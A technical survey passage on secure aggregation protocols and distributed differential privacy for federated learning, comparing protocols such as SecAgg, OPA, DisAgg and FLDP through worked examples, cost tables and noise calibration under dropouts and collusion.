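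An update stays hidden as long as at least one server keeps its shares secret. Every server must also finish its part, because the total can't be recovered if one share is missing. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) objects that the servers need a lot of computing power and that it is hard to ensure they don't collude. If one company runs all the servers, its users have little reason to believe the servers are separate, while an outside operator takes on work that grows with every client. Hospitals may find it easier to arrange independent servers, since several members of a network could each run one.

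### Reducing the number of masks

Most of SecAgg's overhead comes from masking every client against every other client. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* introduced SecAgg+ in 2020, in which each client shares masks and secrets only with a small random set of neighbours. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. If 1,000 clients have 50 neighbours each and 100 clients drop out, the server rebuilds about 5,400 masks (900 self-masks and about 4,500 pairwise masks), compared with 90,900 in SecAgg.

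Each client now depends on a few neighbours instead of the whole group. If an attacker controls enough of a client's neighbours, it can collect their shares and remove the client's masks. Choosing neighbours at random makes this very unlikely as long as the fraction of corrupt clients stays below a chosen limit. SecAgg+ also gives a weaker guarantee about the size of the group that hides each update. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou point out that it guarantees only that the server will add each honest client's update to those of a certain fraction of the other honest clients. In a network of ten hospitals, giving each client fewer neighbours would save little and shrink an already small group. Aggregating in tiers also reduces the number of pairs, but it has drawbacks too.

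Turbo-Aggregate, by So and colleagues, divides the clients into groups arranged in a circle. Each group adds its updates to a masked running total and passes it to the next group, along with redundant coded data that can fill in for clients that drop out. With n clients, the total time grows as n log n instead of n². In tests on up to 200 cloud machines, it ran up to 40 times faster than SecAgg, and dropouts hardly slowed it down. However, the groups have to take turns, and Turbo-Aggregate assumes that all parties are honest but curious.

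The server needs only the sum of the masks on the uploads it received, and LightSecAgg, from 2022, lets it recover that sum directly. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Each client creates one mask, encodes it into shares and sends a share to every other client. After the uploads, each remaining client adds the shares that belong to the clients whose uploads arrived, and sends the result to the server. Adding shares of separate masks gives a share of their sum, so the server can decode the total mask in one operation. In the example with 100 clients and 10 dropouts, it recovers one mask instead of rebuilding 990.

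Before the server can use their uploads, the clients must send each other coded data that is about as long in total as an update. They can prepare their masks while the model is training, but in simulations by Mehmood and colleagues this barely changed the total time because other stages took longer.

### One message per client

Clients in all these protocols have to wait for each other at some point. In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) argue that this waiting makes a protocol slow even when its computations are fast. They propose that each client send a single message whenever it is ready, and that a committee of other clients then help the server remove the masks. According to Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, Willow's committee has to stay the same throughout and go through two setup steps.

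Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's protocol, One-shot Private Aggregation (OPA), lets the committee change every round and requires each member to send only one message. It uses a generator that expands the sum of several seeds into the sum of their masks. A simple version of the generator multiplies each seed by a public number, here 17, modulo 100.

Suppose the three clients pick the seeds 4, 9 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Multiplying the seeds by 17 gives the masks 68, 53 and 34, so the clients send the updates 7, 12 and 5 as 75, 65 and 39. These add up to 79. Each client also splits its seed into shares for the committee, whose members add the shares they hold and send the results to the server. The server learns from these results only that the seeds add up to 15. It multiplies 15 by 17 to get 55 and subtracts this from 79, which leaves 24, the sum of the updates. Multiplication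 alone would be easy to break, so the real generator multiplies a seed of 2,048 numbers by a large public matrix and rounds the results.

If a client drops out before sending its message, the committee leaves out its seed. But the generator needs a lot of computation and memory. Calculating each entry of the mask takes 2,048 multiplications, so a client with a million parameters does about 2 billion. The matrix also has 2,048 entries per parameter. Mehmood and colleagues could not include OPA in a test with 1.1 million parameters because it needed too much memory. At 16 bytes per entry, the matrix alone would take about 36 GB if the program stored all of it.

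OPA also increases the amount of data each client sends, though each sends only one message. For 50,000 values and 20,000 clients, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou calculate that each client sends 2.36 MB, about 12 times the size of the plain update at four bytes per value. They used a committee of 50, of which at least 34 must respond. Corrupt and missing members together must make up less than a third of the committee. If 1% of all clients are corrupt and 1% of the committee drops out, the probability that a randomly chosen committee breaks this limit is at most about 1 in 20,000.

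The OPA paper's main speed comparison makes OPA look better than it would in most training. With 1,000 clients, the server took 0.31 seconds with OPA, 10.1 with SecAgg+ and 71.3 with SecAgg. Each client's update was a single number, so the test hardly measures the time spent generating long masks, which is where OPA is slowest. Bonawitz and colleagues' SecAgg prototype needed only 4.9 seconds of server computation for 1,000 clients with 100,000 values each, so much of the 71.3 seconds probably comes from the software and the simulated network. In a further test with 1,000 values per update, OPA's server was still clearly the fastest, but when there were few clients, they did better with another protocol, Flamingo.

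### Committees that add the updates

DisAgg, which Mehmood and colleagues published in May 2026, splits updates into shares instead of masking them. Each client sends its shares to a committee of clients called aggregators. Each aggregator adds the shares it receives and sends the sum to the server, which reconstructs the total. This resembles additive sharing across several servers, but clients do the servers' work, and the server can reconstruct the total even if some aggregators drop out.

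DisAgg shortens the shares by packing several parameters into each number. In one setup with 10,000 clients, 10,000 parameters and 220 aggregators, it packs 100 parameters into each number, so a share contains 100 numbers of 16 bytes. Each client uploads 220 shares, or about 352 KB, compared with 40 KB for the plain update at four bytes per parameter. Each aggregator downloads about 16 MB.

Mehmood and colleagues compared DisAgg with OPA for 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters. They assumed that 10% of clients might collude and another 10% might drop out, and chose the best committee size for each protocol. The times below are for one round of aggregation.

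| Stage | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Client communication | 6.9 s | 13.6 s |
| Client computation | 27.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Committee communication | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Committee computation | 0.2 s | 18.8 s |
| Server computation | 211.2 s | 8.9 s |
| Total | 298.3 s | 65.3 s |

DisAgg was 4.6 times faster in this test, and at least 3 times faster in the main tests with 10,000 or more clients and parameters. With only 1,000 parameters, its advantage was about 10%. All of these tests were simulations on one machine. The researchers measured computing time but calculated communication time from assumed 5G speeds of 2 MB per second for uploads and 20 MB per second for downloads.

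DisAgg's advantage over OPA depends on connection speeds and committee size. When 40% of clients had 3G connections, DisAgg was 20–30% slower than OPA because the aggregators were slow to download their shares. For OPA's original packing of 16 numbers, Mehmood and colleagues' cost model predicts that DisAgg would run at between half and 3.9 times OPA's speed, depending on the number of clients and parameters.

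Aggregators also do much more than their share of the work. With a million clients and a million parameters, each aggregator in DisAgg's fastest setup would download more than 12 GB per round, compared with about 32 MB for an OPA committee member. A larger DisAgg committee would reduce the download to about 269 MB per aggregator and still be three times faster than OPA. Many phone users would object to downloading even that much each round.

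The difference between the two protocols was larger when training was included. A round of fine-tuning a small language model with 297,000 trainable parameters took 74 seconds without secure aggregation, 76 with DisAgg and 362 with OPA. About 124 seconds of OPA's time was spent on setup, which clients could reuse in later rounds.

The next table shows how the costs grow, again without constant factors. A is the number of committee members, and λ is the length of OPA's seed (2,048). The first five rows are simplified versions of the costs Mehmood and colleagues list, and the last comes from counting the shares.

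| Protocol | Computation per client | Data per client | Server computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | n² + nd | n + d | n²d |
| SecAgg+ | log² n + d log n | log n + d | n log² n + nd log n |
| LightSecAgg | d log n | n + d | d log n |
| OPA | λd + A | d + A | nd + λd + A log A |
| DisAgg | d log A | d + A | d log A |
| Additive shares, m servers | md | md | nd on each server |

DisAgg's row leaves out the work of the aggregators, each of which adds up n shares. The formulas also omit large constant factors. OPA's client computation does not grow with n, but with 100 clients it takes about 20 times as many operations per parameter as SecAgg's.

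### Protection against malicious parties

Most of the measured times assume that everyone follows the protocol. A malicious server could attack SecAgg by inventing all but one of the clients in a round, collecting every share of the real client's secrets and removing that client's masks. It could also tell some clients that a client had dropped out and tell others that it had not, to collect both kinds of share for that client.

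To prevent the first attack, SecAgg needs a public register of identities, so that clients can sign their keys and check each other's signatures. To prevent the second, it adds a fifth stage in which clients sign the list of uploads they were told about and check that enough others signed the same list. Bonawitz and colleagues expect these measures to add only slightly to computation and data, but did not include them in their timings. The extra stage also adds another wait for the slowest client.

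With stronger security, a round can tolerate fewer dropouts. If only the server is malicious, SecAgg requires shares from more than half the clients, so a round with 100 clients can lose up to 49. If the server may also collude with up to a third of the clients, SecAgg requires shares from more than two-thirds, so the same round can lose at most 33. A network of five hospitals would then need four to finish. Dropouts also reduce the noise in the sum, which matters for differential privacy even when the protocol recovers the sum.

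Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou designed OPA to resist a malicious server without an extra stage. Each client shares one more secret with the committee, and the committee passes the additional shares to the server along with its usual message. Clients still have to sign their messages. Otherwise the server could combine one client's real message with fake ones that all contain zero, and the total would equal that client's update.

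DisAgg assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server could appoint its accomplices as aggregators, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest drawing the committee with a public source of randomness that the server doesn't control. They also calculate that keeping corrupt and missing aggregators below a third of the committee would require a larger committee and reduce DisAgg's advantage over OPA.

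### Checking updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation also hides bad updates. A malicious client can send values far outside the agreed range, and the server sees only their effect on the total. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest repeating the round with other clients if the total is obviously wrong, but admit that subtler changes, such as doubling an update, would be hard to notice.

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its values are within range without revealing them. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one such proof would take more resources than the rest of SecAgg. Later systems use more efficient proofs. RoFL can detect that a client has misbehaved, and ACORN can identify and remove the client. But according to Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, ACORN needs at least six rounds of messages, and more as the number of clients grows.

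In OPA, a client would need to prove that it shared its seed correctly, that it made its mask from that seed, and that its update is within range. With a standard method, each committee member would have to compute about 34,000 exponentiations, which are slow cryptographic calculations, for 1,000 clients. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe proofs that leave most of the checking to the server, but they have not implemented them, so OPA's published times include no input checks.

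Differential privacy makes these checks more important. Without secure aggregation, a server providing client-level differential privacy can clip every update itself. With secure aggregation, only the client sees its update, so the server must either trust the client to clip it or require a proof, which adds computation. A client that skips clipping mainly weakens its own privacy, but it can also shift the shared model much further than the clipping bound should allow.

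## Fitting the noise into the arithmetic of secure aggregation

After clipping its update, a client adds its share of the noise and masks the result. The standard theory of differential privacy uses Gaussian noise, which can take any real value. Secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo a fixed limit, so it cannot represent fractions or values outside its range. The client therefore has to round its update, draw its noise in whole numbers, and use a range wide enough for the total. These steps take little computing time, but using too few bits per parameter makes the model worse.

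Real-valued noise causes problems even without secure aggregation. *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) points out that computers can't represent Gaussian noise exactly, and that the small numerical errors can break the privacy guarantee. According to Kairouz and colleagues, most earlier work that combined distributed DP with secure aggregation ignored both limited precision and modular arithmetic.

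### The distributed discrete Gaussian method

The method Kairouz and colleagues published in 2021 uses the discrete Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over the integers. Each integer x has a probability proportional to e^(−x²/(2s²)), where s sets the width.

Suppose two clients train a model with four parameters. The clipping bound is 1 and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Client A's update is (0, 0, 2, 0) and client B's is (1, 0, 0, 0).

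1. Clip. A shrinks its update to (0, 0, 1, 0). B's already has length 1.
2. Rotate. Both clients flip the signs of the same randomly chosen parameters, here only the third. They then multiply by a fixed matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½. A gets (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and B gets (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).
3. Scale. Both divide by the rounding step γ, here 0.04. A gets (−12.5, −12.5, 12.5, 12.5) and B gets 12.5 four times.
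4. Round. Each value moves up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average (42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30%). A gets (−12, −13, 13, 12) and B gets (13, 12, 12, 13).
5. Add noise. A draws (3, −5, 1, −2) and gets (−9, −18, 14, 10). B draws (−2, 4, −1, 3) and gets (11, 16, 11, 16).
6. Reduce modulo 100. A's numbers become (91, 82, 14, 10), and B's stay the same.
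7. Sum. Secure aggregation gives the server (2, 98, 25, 26).
8. Decode. The server reads numbers above 50 as negative, so 98 becomes −2. It multiplies by 0.04 and reverses the rotation and the sign flips.

The server ends up with (1.02, 0.06, 1.02, 0.10). The true sum of the clipped updates is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the difference comes from noise and rounding.

The rotation spreads each update evenly over all the parameters. Without it, one parameter with an unusually large total could overflow the range, so the designer would have to widen the range for every parameter. The random signs can be public because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on them.

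Multiplying by an arbitrary matrix would take d² operations for d parameters, or 121 trillion for a model with 11 million. Kairouz and colleagues rotate with a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, for which a fast algorithm needs only about d log d operations. Its size must be a power of two, so the client first adds zeros to extend the list from 11 million parameters to 16.8 million entries. The algorithm then makes 24 passes over the list, using about 400 million additions and subtractions in total. By the earlier estimate of six operations per parameter for each record, training on 30,000 records takes about two trillion operations, so the rotation adds about 0.02% to the client's computation. The server reverses the rotation once per round, however many clients take part.

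The other steps take time proportional to d. Rounding and adding noise each need one random number per parameter. Rounding can make an update longer than the clipping bound, so the client repeats the rounding until the update's length falls below a set limit. With the setting that Kairouz and colleagues used in most of their experiments, each attempt has at least a 39% chance of success, so a client needs at most about 2.5 attempts on average.

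### Choosing the range and the number of bits

If each number has b bits, the modulus is 2^b and the range covers a width of γ · 2^b in the model's own units. To make overflow rare, Kairouz and colleagues choose γ so that

γ · 2^b = 2k · √( c²n²/d + nγ²/4 + σ²c² )

Here c is the clipping bound, n is the number of clients, σ is the noise multiplier, and k is the number of standard deviations that fit on each side of zero. The first term under the root is the size of the combined updates if they all point in the same direction. The second is the rounding error and the third is the noise.

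A total that falls outside the range wraps around to the other end. In the example modulo 100, a total of 53 would come out as −47. Wrapping does not harm privacy, because it only changes a result that is already noisy, but it changes the parameter by a large amount in the wrong direction. If the totals follow a bell curve and the model has a million parameters, about 48,000 of them wrap in each round with k = 2, about 2,800 with k = 3 and about 66 with k = 4.

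A larger k means coarser rounding for the same number of bits, which requires more noise. Random rounding increases the squared length of an update by up to γ²d/4 on average, so one client can change the sum by more than c, and the noise has to grow to give the same guarantee. More noise needs a wider range, which makes the rounding coarser still.

For a model with about a million parameters (2^20), 100 clients, a noise multiplier of 1 and k = 4, rounding raises the required noise by about 0.2% with 16 bits, 3% with 14 bits and 16% with 13 bits. With 12 bits there is no solution, because every increase in the noise forces a coarser rounding step, which requires even more noise. Lowering k to 3 makes 12 bits possible, but the noise is then about 50% higher and many more totals wrap.

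The same formula shows how the other settings affect the number of bits:

- Noise. Ten times the noise needs a range ten times as wide, which takes 3.3 more bits at the same rounding step.
- Clients. In this example, the combined updates outweigh the noise only above about 1,000 clients. Beyond that, each doubling of the number of clients adds about one bit. For a network of five hospitals this term hardly matters.
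- Model size. Four times as many parameters need about one more bit, because the extra length from rounding grows with the square root of d.
- Clipping bound. Halving c halves the updates, the noise and the range together, so the same number of bits still works. The choice of c affects accuracy in other ways, since a low bound distorts more updates.

### Size of the upload

For a model with 11 million parameters, 20 bits per parameter are enough even with a noise multiplier of 10, and rounding adds only about 1% to the noise in that case. The update then takes 27.5 MB, compared with 44 MB as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Masks don't make it larger, since masked values stay within the same range. Fitting the noise into modular arithmetic therefore doesn't have to enlarge the upload, though an unprotected client could send 16-bit numbers, which would take 22 MB.

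The zeros added for the rotation can cancel most of this saving. The client must send all 16.8 million rotated values, which take 41.9 MB at 20 bits each. Kairouz and colleagues describe several ways to add fewer zeros. A related family of matrices also allows sizes of 12 times a power of two, which would reduce the example to 12.6 million values and 31.5 MB. A rotation based on the Fourier transform needs at most one extra zero, so the upload stays at 27.5 MB, and it still takes about d log d operations. Their experiments used the Walsh–Hadamard version, and the added zeros lengthened the update for one model, with 5,000,500 parameters, by two-thirds.

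### Accuracy at different bit widths

In their 2021 experiments, Kairouz and colleagues compared the method with central DP based on continuous Gaussian noise. For estimating an average, 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match it. They also trained three models:

- An image network with about a million parameters learned to recognise handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, with 100 of them in each round. It matched the continuous version when it had enough bits. With ε = 3 and k = 4 there was a slight gap, which they attribute partly to a looser method of calculating the privacy budget.
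- A model that predicts tags for questions on the website Stack Overflow failed to learn with 12 bits, except at ε = 15, where the noise was weakest. This is the model with 5,000,500 parameters.
- A model that predicts the next word in Stack Overflow posts performed as well as the continuous version in a run with 18 bits and 1,000 clients per round.

As the formula suggests, low values of k left visible errors from wrapping, and high values hurt accuracy when there were few bits. Limiting the length of rounded updates could determine whether a model learned at all with few bits, but made no noticeable difference with many.

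These results show that discrete noise is about as good as continuous noise, but they don't show that strong privacy is possible with little loss of accuracy. The next-word model reached its target accuracy of about 25.2% with a noise multiplier of about 0.07. Noise multipliers of 0.5 and 0.3 correspond to an ε of about 10 and 234, so the most accurate run had almost no formal protection. The ε values also hold only if the attacker doesn't know which clients took part in each round. The server usually does know, so the guarantee against the server is weaker than the published figures.

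### Noise that adds up exactly

The sum of independent continuous Gaussian noise terms is also Gaussian, but this isn't quite true of discrete Gaussians. Suppose two clients draw noise of equal width and the total is z. The most likely way to reach z is for each client to draw z/2, which is possible only if z is even. Odd totals are therefore slightly rarer than they would be under a true discrete Gaussian.

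The difference shrinks quickly as the noise gets wider. Kairouz and colleagues show that when each of two clients adds noise with a variance of 3, the probability of any total differs from the ideal by less than one part in a trillion. Large models need much wider noise than this anyway, because rounding lengthens their update vectors. An earlier approach avoided the problem by having all clients draw the same noise from a shared secret seed, but any client could then subtract that noise from the total.

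The problem is serious when many clients each add very little noise. Suppose 10,000 clients count how many of them have a certain condition, and the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. Each client's share of the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.1. A discrete Gaussian that narrow gives 0 practically every time, so the total would almost certainly contain no noise. Multiplying all the values by 20 before adding noise would fix this, but each value would need about four more bits.

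Agarwal and colleagues instead use Skellam noise, which is the difference between two random counts drawn from the same Poisson distribution. The sum of independent Skellam draws is also exactly Skellam, and its variance is the sum of their variances. In the counting example, about 1% of the clients would draw 1 or −1 and the rest would draw 0, and the total would have a variance of exactly 100. Skellam noise was also easier to program in 2021, when standard software packages could draw Poisson numbers but not discrete Gaussians. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a naive implementation of a discrete Gaussian sampler could destroy the privacy guarantee.

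Skellam noise protects slightly less well than Gaussian noise of the same variance. Agarwal and colleagues measure this with Rényi DP, a variant of DP in which a number α sets how much weight rare outcomes get. If one client can change a total by at most Δ and the noise has variance μ, the privacy loss is at most

αΔ²/(2μ) + min{ ((2α − 1)Δ² + 6Δ)/(4μ²), 3Δ/(2μ) }.

The first term is the privacy loss with Gaussian noise. In the counting example, with Δ = 1, μ = 100 and α = 10, the first term is 0.05 and the second adds 0.0006, or about 1%. In training on handwriting, Shakespeare's plays and Stack Overflow posts, Skellam noise matched continuous and discrete Gaussian noise under realistic settings. For large models, the choice between Skellam and discrete Gaussian noise is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. *Skellam Mixture Mechanism* (2022) proposes another variant.

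Chen, Özgür and Kairouz (2022), in *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning*, don't add noise to the value at all. Each client turns its value x, between −c and c, into a probability

p = ½ + θx/c,

where θ is at most ¼. It then flips m coins that each land heads with probability p, and sends the number of heads. Suppose c = 1, θ = ¼ and m = 10. A client with the value 0.4 has p = 0.6 and sends about 6. If 100 clients all hold 0.4, the server receives about 600 heads out of 1,000. Subtracting the 500 it would expect from fair coins and dividing by mnθ = 250 gives 0.4.

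The total can't exceed the number of coins, so it can't wrap around. In this example it fits in 10 bits. Stronger privacy requires fewer coins or coins closer to fair, so the upload shrinks as ε falls, whereas methods that add noise need more bits. Chen and colleagues prove that the error is of the same order as with Gaussian noise. The coin method also avoids the wrapping that slightly biases the totals in the other methods and complicates proofs that training will converge. However, clients must first convert their updates into a somewhat longer list of evenly small values.

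*Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation* (Vithana, Cadambe and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding modular arithmetic. Clients add large real-valued Gaussian noise, coordinated beforehand so that most of it cancels in the sum. After this setup, each client sends one message, and the server only adds them. If every client responds, the error is of the same order as with central DP. If 10 of 100 clients drop out, some noise no longer cancels, and the mean squared error is about a tenth of local DP's, ignoring constant factors. Distributed DP with secure aggregation would reduce it to about a ninetieth of local DP's. Real-valued noise also reintroduces the numerical errors that discrete noise avoids.

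### Using encryption noise as privacy noise

A client could skip adding separate noise if the other clients' updates were random enough to replace it, a possibility that Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) examined in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*. Suppose three clients' updates are zero for the last quarter of the parameters and a fourth client's is not. The sum then equals the fourth client's values there, so a change to one of its records can be visible. To prevent this, the other clients' updates would have to vary in every direction in which one client's update can change. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr conclude that this almost never holds for large neural networks, so clients still have to add noise.

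Encryption is a more reliable source of randomness. *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Stevens, Skalka and colleagues, 2021) presents FLDP, a protocol based on a problem known as learning with errors. The problem is to find a secret list of numbers after someone has multiplied it by a large public matrix and added a small random error to each result. Simple algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them, so the results look random and can serve as a mask.

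The earlier OPA example shows how this works if the clients also add errors. Their updates are 7, 12 and 5, and their masks are 68, 53 and 34. They draw the errors 1, −2 and 2, so they send 76, 63 and 41, which add up to 80 modulo 100. A separate secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the seeds, from which it calculates the total mask, 55, and subtracts it from 80 to get 25. The correct sum is 24, and the remaining 1 is the sum of the errors. The clients don't reveal their errors, so the server can't remove them, and they also serve as the privacy noise.

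Only the short seeds need full secure aggregation. In tests by Stevens and colleagues, a seed had 710 to 750 numbers and an update had 100,000. The table compares FLDP's times with those of the 2017 SecAgg prototype. For the smaller group, FLDP had 478 clients and SecAgg had 500. The dropout rate was 29% for FLDP and 30% for SecAgg.

| Clients | Dropouts | FLDP server | SecAgg server | FLDP client | SecAgg client |
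|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | none | 0.31 s | 2.0 s | 0.08 s | 0.85 s |
| 1,000 | none | 0.67 s | 4.9 s | 0.09 s | 1.7 s |
| About 500 | about 30% | 0.50 s | 143.4 s | 0.09 s | 0.85 s |
| 1,000 | about 30% | 21.9 s | 413.8 s | 0.10 s | 1.7 s |

With dropouts, FLDP's server was nearly 300 times faster for the smaller group and 19 times faster for the larger one. These ratios are rough because the two systems ran on different machines several years apart. FLDP's times are also uneven. The server took 0.38 seconds with 625 clients and 29% dropouts, less than with 478 clients, and the jump to 21.9 seconds for 1,000 clients is much larger than the quadratic growth Stevens and colleagues expect. All these times are for the case where everyone follows the protocol.

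FLDP saves less on communication. For 500 clients and updates of 20,000 values, FLDP increased the data each client sends by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2 for SecAgg. Both factors fall as the model grows, because the keys, seeds and shares become a smaller part of the total. In the setting for 478 clients, each masked value takes 25 bits, so an update of 11 million parameters would take about 34 MB.

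A small hospital network would gain nothing from FLDP. Each client does about 710 multiplications per parameter regardless of the number of clients, or 7.8 billion for a model with 11 million parameters. With SecAgg, each of five hospitals generates only 55 million mask numbers. Storing the entire public matrix for FLDP would also take a client about 31 GB at four bytes per entry.

Stevens and colleagues measured accuracy separately, by training in a single process and saving the noisy gradients for the aggregation tests. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they reached 95% accuracy with ε of at most 2, matching an earlier result with central DP. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they reached 70% with ε of at most 4, which also matched central DP but was below the 77.4% reached without noise. The CIFAR-10 network contained batch normalisation, which would weaken the privacy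 guarantee if it combined values from several clients' images.

The experiments never used encryption noise as strong as privacy requires. Its standard deviation in the sum was about 0.04 in the timing runs, while the accuracy runs used privacy noise with a standard deviation of at least 1. The timings should still hold, because adding more noise doesn't change the number of operations and makes the encryption harder to break.

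The guarantee against the server is computational, so it holds only if the server can't solve the underlying problem. An attacker who recovered a client's seed would see that client's update with only the client's small share of the noise. SecAgg has a similar weakness, since its masks come from a pseudorandom generator. For learning with errors, mathematicians have proved that breaking the encryption is as hard as certain well-studied lattice problems, but only if the errors are above a minimum width. For a seed of 710 numbers, that width is about 53, but the timing runs used only 3.2. Stevens and colleagues know of no attack that exploits such narrow errors, and FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme submitted to the US standards competition for quantum-resistant cryptography, makes a similar choice.

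## Keeping the right amount of noise in the total

Distributed DP gives the promised ε only if the total contains the planned amount of noise. The noise falls short when clients drop out, when colluding clients subtract what they added, or when a client never adds its share. Designers can correct for all of this, but the corrections add noise, traffic or time. Central DP, local DP and secure aggregation without DP need none of these corrections.

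### How dropouts weaken the guarantee

Suppose 100 clients each add noise with variance σ²/100, and 40 of them drop out before uploading. Secure aggregation still recovers the sum of the other 60 updates, but its noise has variance 0.6σ². The standard deviation is about 0.77σ instead of σ, so the round uses more of the privacy budget than planned.

Jiang and colleagues measured this effect with Dordis, a federated learning system called Hyades in their preprint. They planned the noise for a final ε of 6. When 40% of the selected clients dropped out of each round, the actual ε was 8.3 for a model that recognises handwritten characters and 8.2 for one that classifies small photographs. The approximate formula for concentrated DP gives almost the same values, 8.1 and 8.2. In another test, they copied the behaviour of 100 real phone users who were often unavailable, and ε reached 8.6 after 150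 rounds.

The obvious remedies work poorly. Stopping training when the privacy budget ran out left the models 19–29% less accurate than training without privacy. Planning for a fixed dropout rate requires a good guess. Assuming 20% exceeded the budget, and assuming 80% added enough noise to reduce accuracy. Assuming 50% was nearly ideal for classifying photographs into 10 classes but reduced accuracy by 16% with 100 classes. The server could also add the missing noise itself, but it would see the poorly protected total first.

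A small hospital network has a simpler option. If a hospital drops out, the others can withhold the shares that unmask the total and repeat the round. The failed attempt takes time but uses none of the privacy budget, because the server learns nothing from it.

### Adding too much noise and removing the surplus

Repeating rounds is impractical with phones, because some of them fail almost every time. Dordis instead uses a scheme called XNoise, in which clients add more noise than necessary and the server later removes the surplus. For n clients, a target variance of σ² and up to T dropouts, it works like this:

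1. Each client draws noise with a total variance of σ²/(n − T), which is enough even if T clients drop out. It draws this noise in T + 1 separate parts and generates each part from its own short seed.
2. It splits the seeds into secret shares and sends them, encrypted, to the other clients.
3. It adds all the noise to its update, masks the result and uploads it.
4. The server announces which clients dropped out. The remaining clients send it the seeds of the parts that the total doesn't need.
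5. The server regenerates those parts and subtracts them from the total. If a client disappears before sending its seeds, the server rebuilds them from the other clients' shares.

The sizes of the parts follow from how much noise each client must contribute. With k dropouts, each of the n − k remaining clients has to supply a variance of σ²/(n − k). One part, with variance σ²/n, therefore always stays. Part k, for k from 1 to T, covers the increase when the number of dropouts goes from k − 1 to k:

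σ²/(n − k) − σ²/(n − k + 1) = σ² / ((n − k + 1)(n − k))

For example, with four clients, a target variance of 1 and up to two dropouts, each client adds noise with variance 1/2, split into parts with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

| Dropouts | Noise each remaining client keeps | Noise in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

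The method needs noise from a distribution, such as the Gaussian or Skellam, for which the sum of independent draws follows the same type of distribution. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, ε stayed at 6 for every dropout rate up to 40%. Accuracy was at most 0.9 percentage points lower than in runs with too little noise.

XNoise made rounds up to 34% longer when no clients dropped out. The increase was at most 19% with 10% dropout and 12% with 30% dropout, because the server had fewer surplus parts to regenerate. The scheme therefore adds the most time when dropout protection is least needed, and a network with reliable clients can reduce that time by choosing a smaller T.

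The extra traffic consists mostly of seed shares, which take 120 bytes each once encrypted. If 100 clients prepare for 50 dropouts, each client sends shares of 50 seeds to 99 others, or about 0.6 MB. Jiang and colleagues report the same figure for 100 sampled clients, 2.4 MB for 200 and up to 5.5 MB for 300. The size of the model doesn't affect this traffic. Without seeds, a client would have to send a full list of corrections, which is 11.9 MB for a model with 5 million parameters and nearly 1.2 GB for one with 500 million.

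A malicious server could understate how many clients had dropped out and so collect seeds for noise that the total still needs. If T is 60% of the clients, this could cut the variance to 40% of the target. Clients therefore sign the round number when they upload, and the server has to show a signature from every client it reports as still present.

Hong, Lin and Duan (2024), in *Lightweight Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and Straggler Resilience*, object that this design requires clients to exchange secret shares in every round, which fails if the links between them are unreliable. Their scheme, LightDP-FL, does not use secure aggregation. Each pair of clients shares a Gaussian noise term that cancels in the sum, and each client also adds its own noise. If a client fails to upload, the noise it shares with other clients stays in the total and makes the model less accurate, but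 the server needs no recovery step. The designer has to set the noise level for the largest expected number of slow and colluding clients. The server also sees each update with only limited noise, so DP alone protects the update, whereas SecAgg's masks hide it completely.

### Allowing for collusion

Suppose a fraction γ of the n clients may collude and subtract their own noise from the total, and each client adds noise with variance v. The honest clients' noise has a total variance of (1 − γ)nv, which must be at least σ². Each client therefore needs

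v = σ² / ((1 − γ)n),

and when everyone takes part, the variance of the noise in the model's update is σ²/(1 − γ).

| Colluding clients | Variance in the total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 1.01σ² | 1.01σ |
| 10 of 100 | 1.11σ² | 1.05σ |
| 2 of 5 | 1.67σ² | 1.29σ |
| 50 of 100 | 2σ² | 1.41σ |
| 4 of 5 | 5σ² | 2.24σ |
| 99 of 100 | 100σ² | 10σ |

With 99 colluders out of 100, every client has to add as much noise as under local DP, and secure aggregation no longer improves accuracy. The server can't remove this extra noise afterwards, as it does with surplus noise in XNoise, because nobody knows which clients are colluding. A system that doesn't remove surplus noise can plan for dropouts the same way. With 100 clients, 10 colluders and 20 dropouts, each client adds noise with variance σ²/70.

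Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) ran new experiments for their survey, *SoK*, to measure how these margins affect accuracy. They trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 100 clients in each round.

| Noise setting | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion margin needed | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Up to half the clients collude | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| All but one collude | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
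| Local DP | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

A noise margin against collusion by half the clients lowered performance by 7.1 percentage points at ε = 1 but only 2.3 at ε = 8, so the margin matters most when the privacy guarantee is strong. Planning for 99 colluders gave worse results than local DP at ε = 1 and ε = 3. By the formula above, both setups should have the same amount of noise, so they probably differed in some other way.

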